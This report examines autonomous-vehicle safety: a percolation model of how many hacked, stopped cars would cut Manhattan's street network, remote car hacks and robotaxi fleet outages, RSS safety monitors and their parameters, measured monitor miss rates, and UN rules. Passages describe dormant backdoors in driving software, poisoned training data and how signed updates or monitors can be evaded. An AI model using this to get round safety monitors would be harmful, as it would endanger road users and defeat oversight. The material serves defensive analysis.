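An attacker could cause a different kind of disruption by making cars stop and stay in place. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many stopped cars it would take to break up Manhattan's street network. They used percolation theory, which studies when scattered obstacles join up into a barrier.

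On a two-lane road, a single stopped car leaves the other lane open. Two stopped cars in different lanes block the road if they are so close together that a third car can't weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set this distance at 14 m, measured between the centres of the two cars. If the road has length L and the cars stop at random, the chance that a given pair is this close is

q = (14/L) × (2 − 14/L).

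If a two-lane road has n stopped cars in each lane, there are n² pairs that could block it. If each pair has probability q of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^(n²). Blocking a road with m lanes requires one stopped car in every lane, each close enough to the next, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − q^(m−1))^(n^m).

On a 1 km road with six stopped cars in each lane, q is about 2.8%. With two lanes there are 36 pairs, and the chance of a blockage is about 64%. With three lanes the chance is only about 15%, because three cars have to line up. With 13 stopped cars in each lane, the chances rise to 99% for two lanes and 82% for three. The formula closely matched both the researchers' traffic simulations and recorded positions of real cars.

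Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan and blocked streets at random using the resulting probabilities. With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas lost their connection to the rest. At about 13, the network broke into pieces of similar size, and drivers could no longer cross most of the city. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply once the network broke up, even though they are spread throughout the city.

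Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10% of what the streets can hold, and about 30% of the cars on the road in medium traffic. In heavier traffic, a smaller share would be enough to break up the network. In very light traffic, even stopping every car may not be enough.

No current robotaxi fleet could do this alone. With up to about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of Manhattan's street connections stayed open, and Waymo has about 4,000 cars across all its cities. But local effects could be severe. In one simulation, 2,500 stopped cars happened to block more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

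A shutdown of all of a large carmaker's cars is a more serious concern. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that the chance of city-wide disruption would be more than 40% if every car from one of these companies stopped during rush hour, and more than 95% if every car from two of them did.

These figures assume that one attack can reach every car a company has sold, but some cars are too old to have an internet connection and others run different software. The model also assumes that cars stop instantly and that nobody pushes or tows them away or drives round them on the pavement. These assumptions make the results too pessimistic. But the model counts a street with one open lane as clear, although a queue would soon form there and could spread to neighbouring streets.

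To limit the damage, Vivek and colleagues propose splitting connected cars among separate networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, a successful attack on any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of cutting parts of the city off from each other. An attacker who wanted to do more would have to break into several networks at once.

Dividing cars among separate networks works only if the networks fail independently. Twenty networks that run the same software could share the same flaw, and an attacker who took over a shared update server could reach all of them at once. The networks would also need separate keys for signing updates and separate staff with access to those keys. A manufacturer can get some of the benefit more easily by releasing each update to a small part of its fleet first and watching for problems. However, malicious software could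 stay inactive until the whole fleet had it, much as a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

### How an attacker could reach many cars

In the best-known demonstration of a remote attack, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a mobile phone network to take control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving it on a motorway. They cut power to the wheels, and in a separate test in a car park they disabled the brakes. Greenberg had agreed to take part, and they attacked only his car. But many other vehicles had the same flaw, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million of them in the United States.

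Owners of those cars had to install the repair from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Manufacturers can now fix such a flaw with an over-the-air update. Gunter and colleagues mention a later remote attack on a Tesla Model S, in which researchers reached the systems that control driving. The flaw affected the whole fleet, but Tesla repaired it fairly quickly.

Several more recent breaches involved companies' servers rather than the cars. In 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues found flaws in a Kia website that would have let them locate, unlock and start millions of cars. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed a similar weakness in a Subaru employee website. Both companies fixed the problems before the researchers published them. Neither flaw gave control of steering or brakes, which usually requires access to other systems.

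Criminals have caused larger losses without touching any cars on the road. A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped its production for about five weeks. Customers could still drive their cars, which suggests that breaking into a carmaker's office and factory systems does not by itself give an attacker control of its vehicles. The attacker would still have to reach the update service, get malicious software signed as genuine, and get past any barrier between the car's internet connection and its brakes.

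An attacker may not need to change the driving software to disrupt traffic. In September 2022, someone used fake orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, who could at least realise that something was wrong. Robotaxis also go where a central system sends them, so an attacker who controlled that system could send many cars to one place while each drove correctly.

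The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that AI can now also break into hardened test networks cheaply, though it did not test this on vehicles. There appears to be no public report of an attacker stopping or steering many cars at once.

### Fleets that stopped by accident

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo then had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars' software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but many of the cars stopped and did not move off again.

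Too many cars were asking Waymo's remote assistants for help at once. Suppose 800 cars each need one minute of help and 40 assistants are on duty. The last car waits 20 minutes, even if every assistant works without a break. So remote help that works for occasional, unrelated problems can fail when one event affects the whole fleet.

Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation lost several minutes getting past another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone. Waymo suspended its service after the mayor demanded it.

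A smaller failure followed on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so this was partly an ordinary jam, which the robotaxis made worse.

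More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Neither a power cut nor a crowd triggered the failure. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a suspected system failure, Caixin Global (2026) reported. They said nobody was hurt, but videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some stalled cars from behind, according to Wang (2026), so stopping was not always safe.

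Where cars stop can matter as much as how many stop. A hundred cars are far too few to break up a city's street network, since they would reach Vivek and colleagues' threshold of 13 cars per kilometre on less than 8 km of a single lane. The Wuhan cars still caused serious disruption because some were on elevated roads, where drivers have few other routes and passengers cannot easily walk away.

The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also stopped companies from expanding their fleets or starting new tests, and it applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Local governments had to carry out stricter safety reviews.

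Stopping is usually reasonable when one car has a fault, but these failures show how it can backfire when a hundred cars stop together. A deliberate attack could be worse, because the attacker could choose rush hour, target bridges and tunnels, and block the company's attempts to restart the cars. Police and firefighters would then need a way to move the cars without relying on the company's servers or on someone answering the phone.

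## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and other checks inside the car

A car can run a second, simpler program, called a monitor, that checks each move its driving policy plans and brakes if the move looks unsafe. The best-known rules for such a check are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, published in 2017. RSS calculates a minimum following distance, but changing one assumption in the formula can halve it, so the rule protects people only if nobody can secretly change its assumptions. Digital signatures and related measures can stop many attackers and owners from changing them, but not the manufacturer, which holds the keys. In recent simulations, monitors also missed many crashes or raised many false alarms.

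### The minimum following distance

No car can avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway has no escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set the narrower goal that a self-driving car should never cause a crash and should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

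Their rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up during its whole response time before it starts to brake. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the car behind | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
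| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | The weakest braking it will then apply | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| b_max | The hardest braking it expects from the car in front | 8 m/s² |

During its response time, the car behind covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. If b_min is 4 m/s², it needs another 31.5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 124.0 m to stop, while the car in front stops in 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 56.3 m. The gap must therefore be at least 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 m. If b_min is 6 m/s², the braking distance falls to 82.7 m and the minimum gap to about 42 m. These gaps correspond to following times of 2.8 s and 1.4 s.

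A car that can brake at 6 m/s² may safely use the shorter gap. But a car that manages only 4, perhaps because of a heavy load or worn tyres, would in the worst case hit the stationary car in front at about 18 m/s (65 km/h) if someone set b_min to 6. Someone who wanted a car to follow more closely could change just this number, without touching the driving policy or the monitor's code. Lowering b_max from 8 to 6 as well would cut the minimum gap to about 23 m.

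If the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking at b_min or harder within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that this prevents the car from hitting the one in front. The gap is safe when the car sets off, and each time it becomes unsafe, the required braking makes it safe again or stops the car before contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distance with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. The guarantee holds only if the car in front never brakes harder than b_max and the sensors measure the gap and the speeds correctly.

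### Cutting in, right of way and hidden road users

RSS also forbids reckless cut-ins. It calculates a safe sideways distance in much the same way, by assuming that two cars drift towards each other during their response times and then correct. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both sideways and lengthways, so a car changing lanes must leave the driver behind enough room to brake.

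Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car changing lanes may still make the driver behind slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring that lane changes never affect anyone else, but rejected the idea because a car following that rule would block traffic. The gap a car may take therefore depends on how quickly and how hard the driver behind is assumed to brake. A manufacturer could make its cars push into smaller gaps by assuming that other drivers react faster and have better brakes.

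Another rule is that right of way is given, not taken. If a car has a green light but another vehicle is stuck in the junction, the car must brake if it has room. It need not slow down for a pedestrian waiting at a red light, but it must stop if the person steps out and there is enough distance to do so. If there isn't, the car is not responsible under RSS.

Intel (2019), which had bought Mobileye two years earlier, described this as part of a social contract in which drivers "give up the right of way if others claim it". As in the hawk-dove game, other drivers could exploit such a car by taking its turn early enough that it has to yield.

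Where a car's view is blocked, it must allow for hidden road users moving at any speed up to a reasonable maximum. Without that maximum, a car could never pull out past a building, because a hidden vehicle might always be coming fast enough to hit it. The maximum is another assumption that someone has to choose. Under this rule, whether Waymo's car approached the double-parked SUV in Santa Monica too fast would depend on how fast a hidden child could reasonably be assumed to run out.

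These assumptions can lead to a crash for which neither party is responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The leader broke the rules but was not in the crash, and RSS had allowed the follower to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance too. Without that assumption, the follower would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it might be hiding a stationary one.

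Finally, a car that can avoid a crash without causing another must do so. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* says the car may even violate traffic laws to avoid the crash. None of the rules mentions the speed limit, so a car in Tesla's Mad Max mode could speed and still comply with RSS if it left large enough gaps.

### Who chooses the assumptions

Cautious assumptions make a car safer but less useful. In the example with b_min at 4, a car that put no limit on how hard the vehicle in front might brake would treat that vehicle as stationary. It would then stay 139 m behind instead of 83 m. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argue that regulation should set the values for these assumptions, because the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of others.

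The engineering standards body IEEE published its standard 2846 in 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may foreseeably do, such as whether a person might suddenly jump sideways into the road. The standard covers a set of common scenarios and does not require developers to use RSS.

Developers still have to choose the numbers, so two manufacturers could follow the standard and keep quite different distances. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, a companion guide, describes ways to choose them for a given type of road and situation. The guide deals with the behaviour of other road users, whereas b_min in the following-distance example describes the car itself. A manufacturer could therefore halve the gap by changing b_min, without changing any assumption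 about other people.

China has written RSS into a standard more directly. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* lists a 2019 standard from a Chinese industry alliance that uses the model to define minimum safe distances and the proper response to danger.

### Are such cars too timid?

Leaving 83 m in front of a car on a busy motorway encourages other drivers to cut in. Each cut-in can make the gap unsafe again, so the car drops back and annoys the drivers behind it. If people find such cars unbearable, they may switch the check off or buy from a company with looser settings.

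Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors expected this objection. They wanted RSS to produce "agile" driving, because an overly defensive car confuses people and blocks traffic. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* goes further and argues that AI-based planners are often too conservative, and that a precisely defined boundary lets a car make "cautious but assertive" manoeuvres. This is plausible, since a planner without a precise limit has to leave extra room. But it also means that RSS permits assertive driving, and how assertive depends on the chosen parameters.

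Simulation results give the objection some support. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added an RSS check to a learned planner on 160 routes with unusual hazards. The average driving score, which rewards progress and penalises infractions, rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the number of successfully completed routes fell from 102 to 89. The check could only request braking, whereas full RSS also includes steering out of danger. The researchers ran each route once, so part of the difference may be chance.

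### A monitor that overrides the driving policy

RSS can run as an independent monitor. The driving policy proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the monitor checks that path against its own model of the surroundings. If the path passes, it goes on to the steering and brakes. If it fails, a simpler controller takes over and slows or stops the car. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a common form of this design, called Simplex, in which a verified safety controller runs beside an unverified one that performs better.

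The monitor can stay the same when an update changes the driving policy, which is useful because road testing alone is too slow to check every update. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require starting over.

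A small monitor is also easier to prove correct than a neural network. Machine-checked proofs of software now take much less work to produce, as Anthropic described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Such a proof can show that the code applies the formula correctly, but not that b_min has a sensible value.

The monitor needs its own way of detecting road users. If it relies on the driving policy's list of objects and the policy has missed a cyclist, the monitor will approve a path through the cyclist. It also needs to check for the relevant dangers; openpilot's limits, for example, do not cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. *Causal Scene Narration* states that checks on distance and speed are not designed to detect misunderstandings, such as when a car takes the wrong direction at a junction.

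*AutoAgent0* tested these parts one at a time, again in simulation.

| Set-up | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based check of each path | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With separate detection of road users as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With a search for another manoeuvre as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The rule-based check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but sometimes left the car with no acceptable path. Adding separate detection made both collisions and this problem less common, because it found road users the planner had missed and removed some false detections.

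In the last set-up, a vision-language model chose another manoeuvre, such as driving round an obstacle, whenever the check rejected all of the planner's paths. The car then finished more routes but had nearly three times as many collisions as when it only slowed or stopped. The designer of the override therefore faces the same choice between caution and progress as the designer of the driving policy. The model also took seconds to decide, which is too slow for an emergency.

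### Missed crashes and false alarms

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested how well monitors predict crashes. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, where other cars cut in on a highway or crossed its path at a junction. The monitors raised alarms but did not brake. One used RSS, and another was a neural network trained to predict collisions from the messages between Apollo's modules. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

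| Monitor | Highway crashes missed | Highway runs with a false alarm | Junction crashes missed | Junction runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 22 of 25 | 7 of 50 | 67 of 99 | 8 of 33 |
| Learned, sensitive setting | 0 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 1 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Learned, strict setting | 4 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 35 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

RSS did even worse on the highway than the table suggests. In the three runs where it raised an alarm before or during a crash, none of the alarms came in the last three seconds before impact, the period the monitors were supposed to recognise. A monitor based on time to collision (how soon two vehicles would meet at their current speeds) missed every highway crash. It caught all 99 crashes at the junction, but it raised an alarm in all 132 runs there, including the 33 without a crash.

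These results come from one version of RSS with one set of parameters. Apollo's perception may also have been part of the problem, since a distance rule cannot react to a car that the software has not detected. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such simple rules suit particular conflicts but work poorly when several vehicles interact.

The learned monitor can raise several false alarms per run even with a low error rate, because it checks the traffic 20 times a second. The researchers set its sensitive version to be wrong at about 5% of safe moments. An average highway run contained about 430 checks, so even a 1% error rate would produce about four false alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response.

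Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tried a different check on Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation with each path it plans. Their monitor checks whether the path matches the explanation. For instance, it should flag a plan if the explanation describes a lane change but the path turns into the kerb. They tested it on 100 plans with sound explanations, and human reviewers judged nine of the plans unsafe.

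| Monitor | Unsafe plans missed | False alarms on safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Two-second following rule | 5 of 9 (56%) | 33 of 91 (36%) |
| Best check of path against explanation | 2 of 9 (22%) | 18 of 91 (20%) |

Nine unsafe plans are too few to estimate rates precisely. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the car-following rule missed 11 and the best explanation check missed eight. The model makes ten plans a second, so a monitor that wrongly rejected a fifth of them would interrupt the car constantly. The researchers left out a third of their original 150 plans because the explanations were unreliable, and a monitor on the road would have to detect unreliable ones itself.

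### Checking traffic law

A monitor can also check whether a car obeys traffic law, if someone first turns the law into precise conditions. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives an example about traffic lights, which in simplified form is

G((green light and no obstacle) ⇒ F[0,100] car moves).

G means "always", and F[0,100] means "at some point within the next 100 time units". A car that waits too long after the light turns green breaks this rule, so legal monitors can detect timid as well as aggressive driving.

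Writing thousands of such conditions by hand is slow. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract driving requirements from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and regulation. The model matched each provision with labels, such as "T-junction", to determine where it applies. It found 95% of the correct labels, but 24% of the labels it assigned were wrong. A wrong label can make a monitor enforce a rule where it does not apply.

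The researchers then installed a legal monitor in cars running 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. 85% of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Experts confirmed the results, which suggests that false alarms were rare, but Jian and colleagues do not report what share of violations the monitor missed.

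Compliance with vague laws is harder to check. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies unclear thresholds as a major obstacle. A monitor can easily test whether a car's speed reached zero before a stop line, and that test would have caught Tesla's rolling stops. Testing whether a car kept a "safe" distance requires a number that the law may not supply.

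Some laws also conflict. A monitor that blocked every crossing of a double yellow line would leave a Waymo car stuck behind a delivery truck, and could stop any car from swerving around a child. For such rules, it may be better to record the violation and have someone judge it afterwards.

### Keeping the software unaltered

A monitor and its parameters are software, so someone who can replace the driving policy may be able to replace them too. Manufacturers can combine several protections against this.

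Signed updates protect software on its way to the car. The manufacturer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the update, and signs it with a secret key. The car recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing b_min from 4 to 6 would change the hash, and the car would reject the update. This stops an outside attacker who controls the download server but not the key, and an owner who tries to install altered software as an update. It does not stop a backdoor that entered the software through poisoned training data before signing.

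Verified start-up protects software already in the car. Each time the car starts, permanent code in a chip checks the signature of the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the driving policy and the monitor. This stops owners who rewrite the car's storage directly, and attackers whose changes need to survive a restart. It can fail if the chip has a flaw, like the one the Berlin researchers exploited in a Tesla. It also cannot detect changes made while the software is running.

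A car can also prove to a server which software it is running, a process called remote attestation. A protected chip records the hash of each program as it starts. The server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, so an altered car cannot reuse an old answer. Attestation exposes changes by owners and attackers but does not prevent them. It also would not expose a device that leaves the software unchanged and feeds it false information, as the unlocking devices for Teslas apparently did.

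Separating the car's computers helps protect against false messages. The internet connection and entertainment system run on one computer, and the driving software and brakes run on others. A gateway between them passes only certain kinds of message, and each computer can add a code that proves its messages are genuine. An attacker who gets in through the mobile network must then also get past the gateway to reach the brakes, and an owner's plug-in device cannot easily imitate one of the car's own computers. If the monitor has its own computer, it can also brake when a backdoor in the driving policy produces a dangerous command.

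Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes after it. If the car regularly sends the latest hash to an outside body, even the manufacturer cannot secretly rewrite earlier entries. The logs do not stop an attacker, an owner or a company from changing the car, but they make the change harder to deny later. Some countries require data recorders, but these are not necessarily tamper-evident.

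None of these protections stops a manufacturer from signing an aggressive policy itself. If the company raises b_min from 4 to 6, its signature is valid and the car starts normally. The new hash matches the one on the server, and the log records a routine update. Volkswagen's defeat device could have passed the same checks.

One remedy would be to require a safety authority, as well as the manufacturer, to sign the monitor and its parameters. The manufacturer could still update the driving policy alone, but it would need the authority's agreement to loosen the limits on that policy. Urgent repairs to the monitor might take longer. The authority would also have to understand what it was signing, which is feasible for a formula with six inputs but not for a neural network with millions of weights.

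## The United Nations rules of 2026 for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global safety rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and keep monitoring them on the road. But the rules set few numerical limits on driving style. An update that makes cars accept smaller gaps in traffic could comply if the manufacturer can justify it, and regulators might never see a small enough change. The rules do not cover supervised driver assistance, including Tesla's.

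### Two treaties, one set of requirements

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted on two matching texts because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on one text, all in favor, according to The Korea Herald. Thirteen parties to the 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the other.

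| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Parties include | EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the parties that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals | A template that each party may put into national law |
| Start | About 30 January 2027 | Established by the June vote, but without effect in a country until that country adopts it |

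News reports gave two different starting dates for the rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had them entering into force in roughly one month, while an official told The Korea Herald's news agency that they would do so in January 2027. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026) supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. The notice, dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The "one month" may refer to the wait for this notice, which came out about five weeks after the vote.

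Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further technical checks, so the country that granted the approval has most of the power over it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a database of vehicle regulations, records that a Swiss delegate asked in January whether one paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities that only receive approved cars. The British delegate answered that it covered only those that grant approvals. A country with aggressive robotaxis on its roads might therefore have to persuade a foreign authority to act. It could still use its own traffic law to decide where cars may run without a driver, and Britain has a separate authorisation system for this.

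The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in Regulation 2022/1426. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers must pass tests and document that their system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios. An amendment in 2026 added requirements for automated valet parking. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU accepts UN regulations in its approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to its own law. If UN Regulation No. 185 becomes an alternative, manufacturers could choose whichever route suits them better.

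### How the car must drive

The general standard is a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the average driver, which is the comparison used in Waymo's published crash rates. But each manufacturer works out for itself what a competent and careful driver would do. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain their method, and no single approach is presumed to be better. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or define good driving behaviour and check the car against it.

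The choice of driver model can determine whether a crash counts against the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the reference driver brakes at 7 m/s², which takes 13.8 m. A driver who reacts in 1 s stops after 27.7 m and avoids the pedestrian, but one who reacts in 1.5 s needs 34.6 m and hits them. A manufacturer that assumed the slower driver could say that a careful human would have hit the pedestrian too. Like Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, such a comparison can also fail to show whether the car was going too fast beforehand.

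The other driving requirements are mostly qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global regulation by the law firm Sidley, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley says the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

The older UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, is more specific than the new rules. It sets the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead by multiplying the car's speed by a minimum following time. In the copy published by Lexploria, this time rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, which gives a minimum gap of 26.7 m at the higher speed. If an update cut the following time to 1.2 s at 60 km/h, the gap would shrink to 20 m, and anyone with a measuring device could show the violation. Under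 the new rules, the manufacturer could argue that 20 m is safe because its software reacts faster than a person.

European legislators faced the same choice with Regulation 2022/1426. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reprints a draft clause requiring a car to be able to "leave sufficient space with the vehicle in front to avoid a collision". The draft allowed the gap to be too small temporarily, for instance after another vehicle cut in. This flexible rule suits wet roads and heavy vehicles better than a fixed table, but it gives a regulator less to measure.

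*UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that cars must also obey traffic rules. This is harder to verify for a car that crosses borders. In its comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that auditing the manufacturer's paperwork is not enough to show that a car follows another country's rules. It wanted tests on that country's roads and a check that the car notices when it crosses the border. This criticism also applies to No. 185 if the authority granting approval relies mainly on documents to verify that a car follows foreign traffic law.

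Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the new UN regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. Some disruption is normal, since a car joining a motorway may make others adjust their speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to state in the guidance that some disruption is normal, with slip roads, traffic lights and turns across traffic as examples. A robotaxi could breach the paragraph by blocking a lane or by forcing its way into a queue. A company could also cite the paragraph in favour of assertive driving, on the grounds that passive cars disrupt traffic, as Waymo has said. The proposal gives no figure for how hard another driver may have to brake before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

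The guidance also covers police instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British proposal lists orders such as pulling over, giving way and moving out of the way. A manufacturer may comply through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car. If the company's servers were down after a failure like the one in Wuhan, only letting the officer drive would work. A car without a steering wheel would need other controls for the officer.

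The guidance, which creates no new obligations, is planned for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation starts. The first manufacturers to seek approval may therefore have to agree with their own national authority on what "unreasonable disruption" means.

### What the manufacturer must show

Regulators will examine the company as well as the car. Each manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of internal procedures for finding and reducing risks from early development until the cars leave service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. If someone lowers the collision penalty in a driving policy, there should be a record of who proposed the change, what tests they ran and who approved it.

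The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car turns across oncoming traffic without endangering anyone, argue that it always leaves a certain margin, and support this with evidence from simulations, a test track and public roads. The authority reviews the argument and can order further tests.

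This approach makes a Volkswagen-style defeat device less useful, because there is no single published drive cycle for it to recognise. Assessors can choose scenarios from the safety case and test inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is meant for. They may also run these tests in simulation, but if the simulator belongs to the manufacturer, the authority must make sure that it runs the same software as the cars.

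A paper Britain submitted in September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. An authority could still examine a requirement that has no such provision through the safety case, but one authority might do so much more rigorously than another. Manufacturers could then favour the more lenient authority, since the others must accept its approvals.

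After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* distinguishes collisions, which are reportable as critical occurrences, from failures to meet the driving requirements. Aggressive driving that breaks a traffic rule can therefore be a reportable failure even when nobody is hurt. If a fleet began passing stopped school buses, as Waymo's did, its manufacturer would presumably have to report this even if no crash had occurred.

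The manufacturer would first have to notice and classify the failures. The engineering body SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. This threshold keeps trivial events from overwhelming regulators, but it also lets the manufacturer, which holds most of the data, make the first judgment about whether a pattern of close passes is serious.

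Each car must carry a data recorder protected against unauthorised access and manipulation. An amendment of May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These images would usually show whether a car cut in before a crash, but they would not cover a near miss in which a cyclist braked hard and avoided the car, unless the braking also triggered a recording.

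### Regulations 155 and 156

Two UN regulations from 2020 cover attacks on a car's software and changes to it. Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer has to identify threats to the vehicle and to the servers that support it, protect against them, watch for attacks on cars in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages inside the car, corrupted updates and staff who abuse their access.

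Regulation 155 covers unlocking devices like those in the Tesla case because they send false information over the car's internal network. A manufacturer that discovers them should assess the weakness and respond. But the regulation treats rogue employees as a threat and makes management responsible for dealing with threats, so a management decision to make the company's cars more aggressive does not count as a cyberattack.

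Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. A manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle has, and make sure the car stays safe if an installation fails. Before each release, it must assess whether the update affects any approved system. If the update would make the approval inaccurate, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or apply for a new one before releasing it.

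*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new rules as consistent with both regulations. The new rules give Regulation 156 a larger role, because once an authority has approved an automated driving system's behaviour, an update to the driving policy affects something approved. Previously, an update that changed only how assertively a car drove might not have affected any approved requirement.

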